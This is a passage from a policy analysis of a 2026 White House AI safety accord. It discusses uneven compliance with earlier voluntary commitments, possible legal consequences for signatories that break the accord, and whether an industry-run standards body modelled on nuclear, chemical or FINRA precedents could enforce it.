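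Experience with earlier promises supports the critics. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published. Even so, companies kept the promises unevenly, and they did poorly on one that, like the accord's internal controls, is expensive to keep and difficult for outsiders to check.

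Breaking the accord could still have legal consequences by other routes. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, though Duball notes that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply if a company claimed to have controls it lacked. On 3 December, the day the White House published the deadlines, the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted monitoring, independent testing and controls on agents, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors normally consider such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. A signatory that failed to keep its promises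 could therefore fare worse, but only once prosecutors suspected it of a crime.

### A standards body run by the industry

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and update them as models improve. This could lead to a formal organisation, as Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton might let the companies' leaders create their own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton's permission could matter because competitors who agree to delay products risk breaking competition law.

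Such a body could supply much of what the accord lacks by defining what counts as an independent auditor, setting a minimum scope for audits and deciding what companies must publish. AI companies already have the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, which supports research and shares good practice but does not punish its members. How much the new organisation adds depends on whether it can punish its own members.

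The American nuclear industry offers the most encouraging precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other companies, visit each plant and grade it. Chief executives hear their plants' grades in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer considers them too. Companies cooperated because another accident anywhere could have shut down all of them. The sociologist Joseph Rees therefore called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

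But the institute also had the backing of a regulator. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for new leadership, and the owner's top executives left.

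The chemical industry started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care after the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in India. King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. At the time, members faced no outside checks and no real threat of expulsion. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined, perhaps because membership gave poor performers a better reputation for little effort.

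An AI standards body would have some of the nuclear industry's incentives, since a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably bring strict regulation for all. But power companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and lost little by sharing their mistakes, while the six signatories include direct competitors who gain customers from each other's delays. The signatories would be writing rules about when to hold back a product, and a company that was ahead would want different rules from one that was behind.

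FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, offers a partial model. It can fine or expel members, most brokers must join to do business with the public, and a federal agency must approve its rules. A similar body for AI could require a board committee that the founder cannot dismiss, and could refuse membership to a company without one. But if membership brought no legal privilege, Meta or SpaceX could leave, and their founders have the votes to make that decision.
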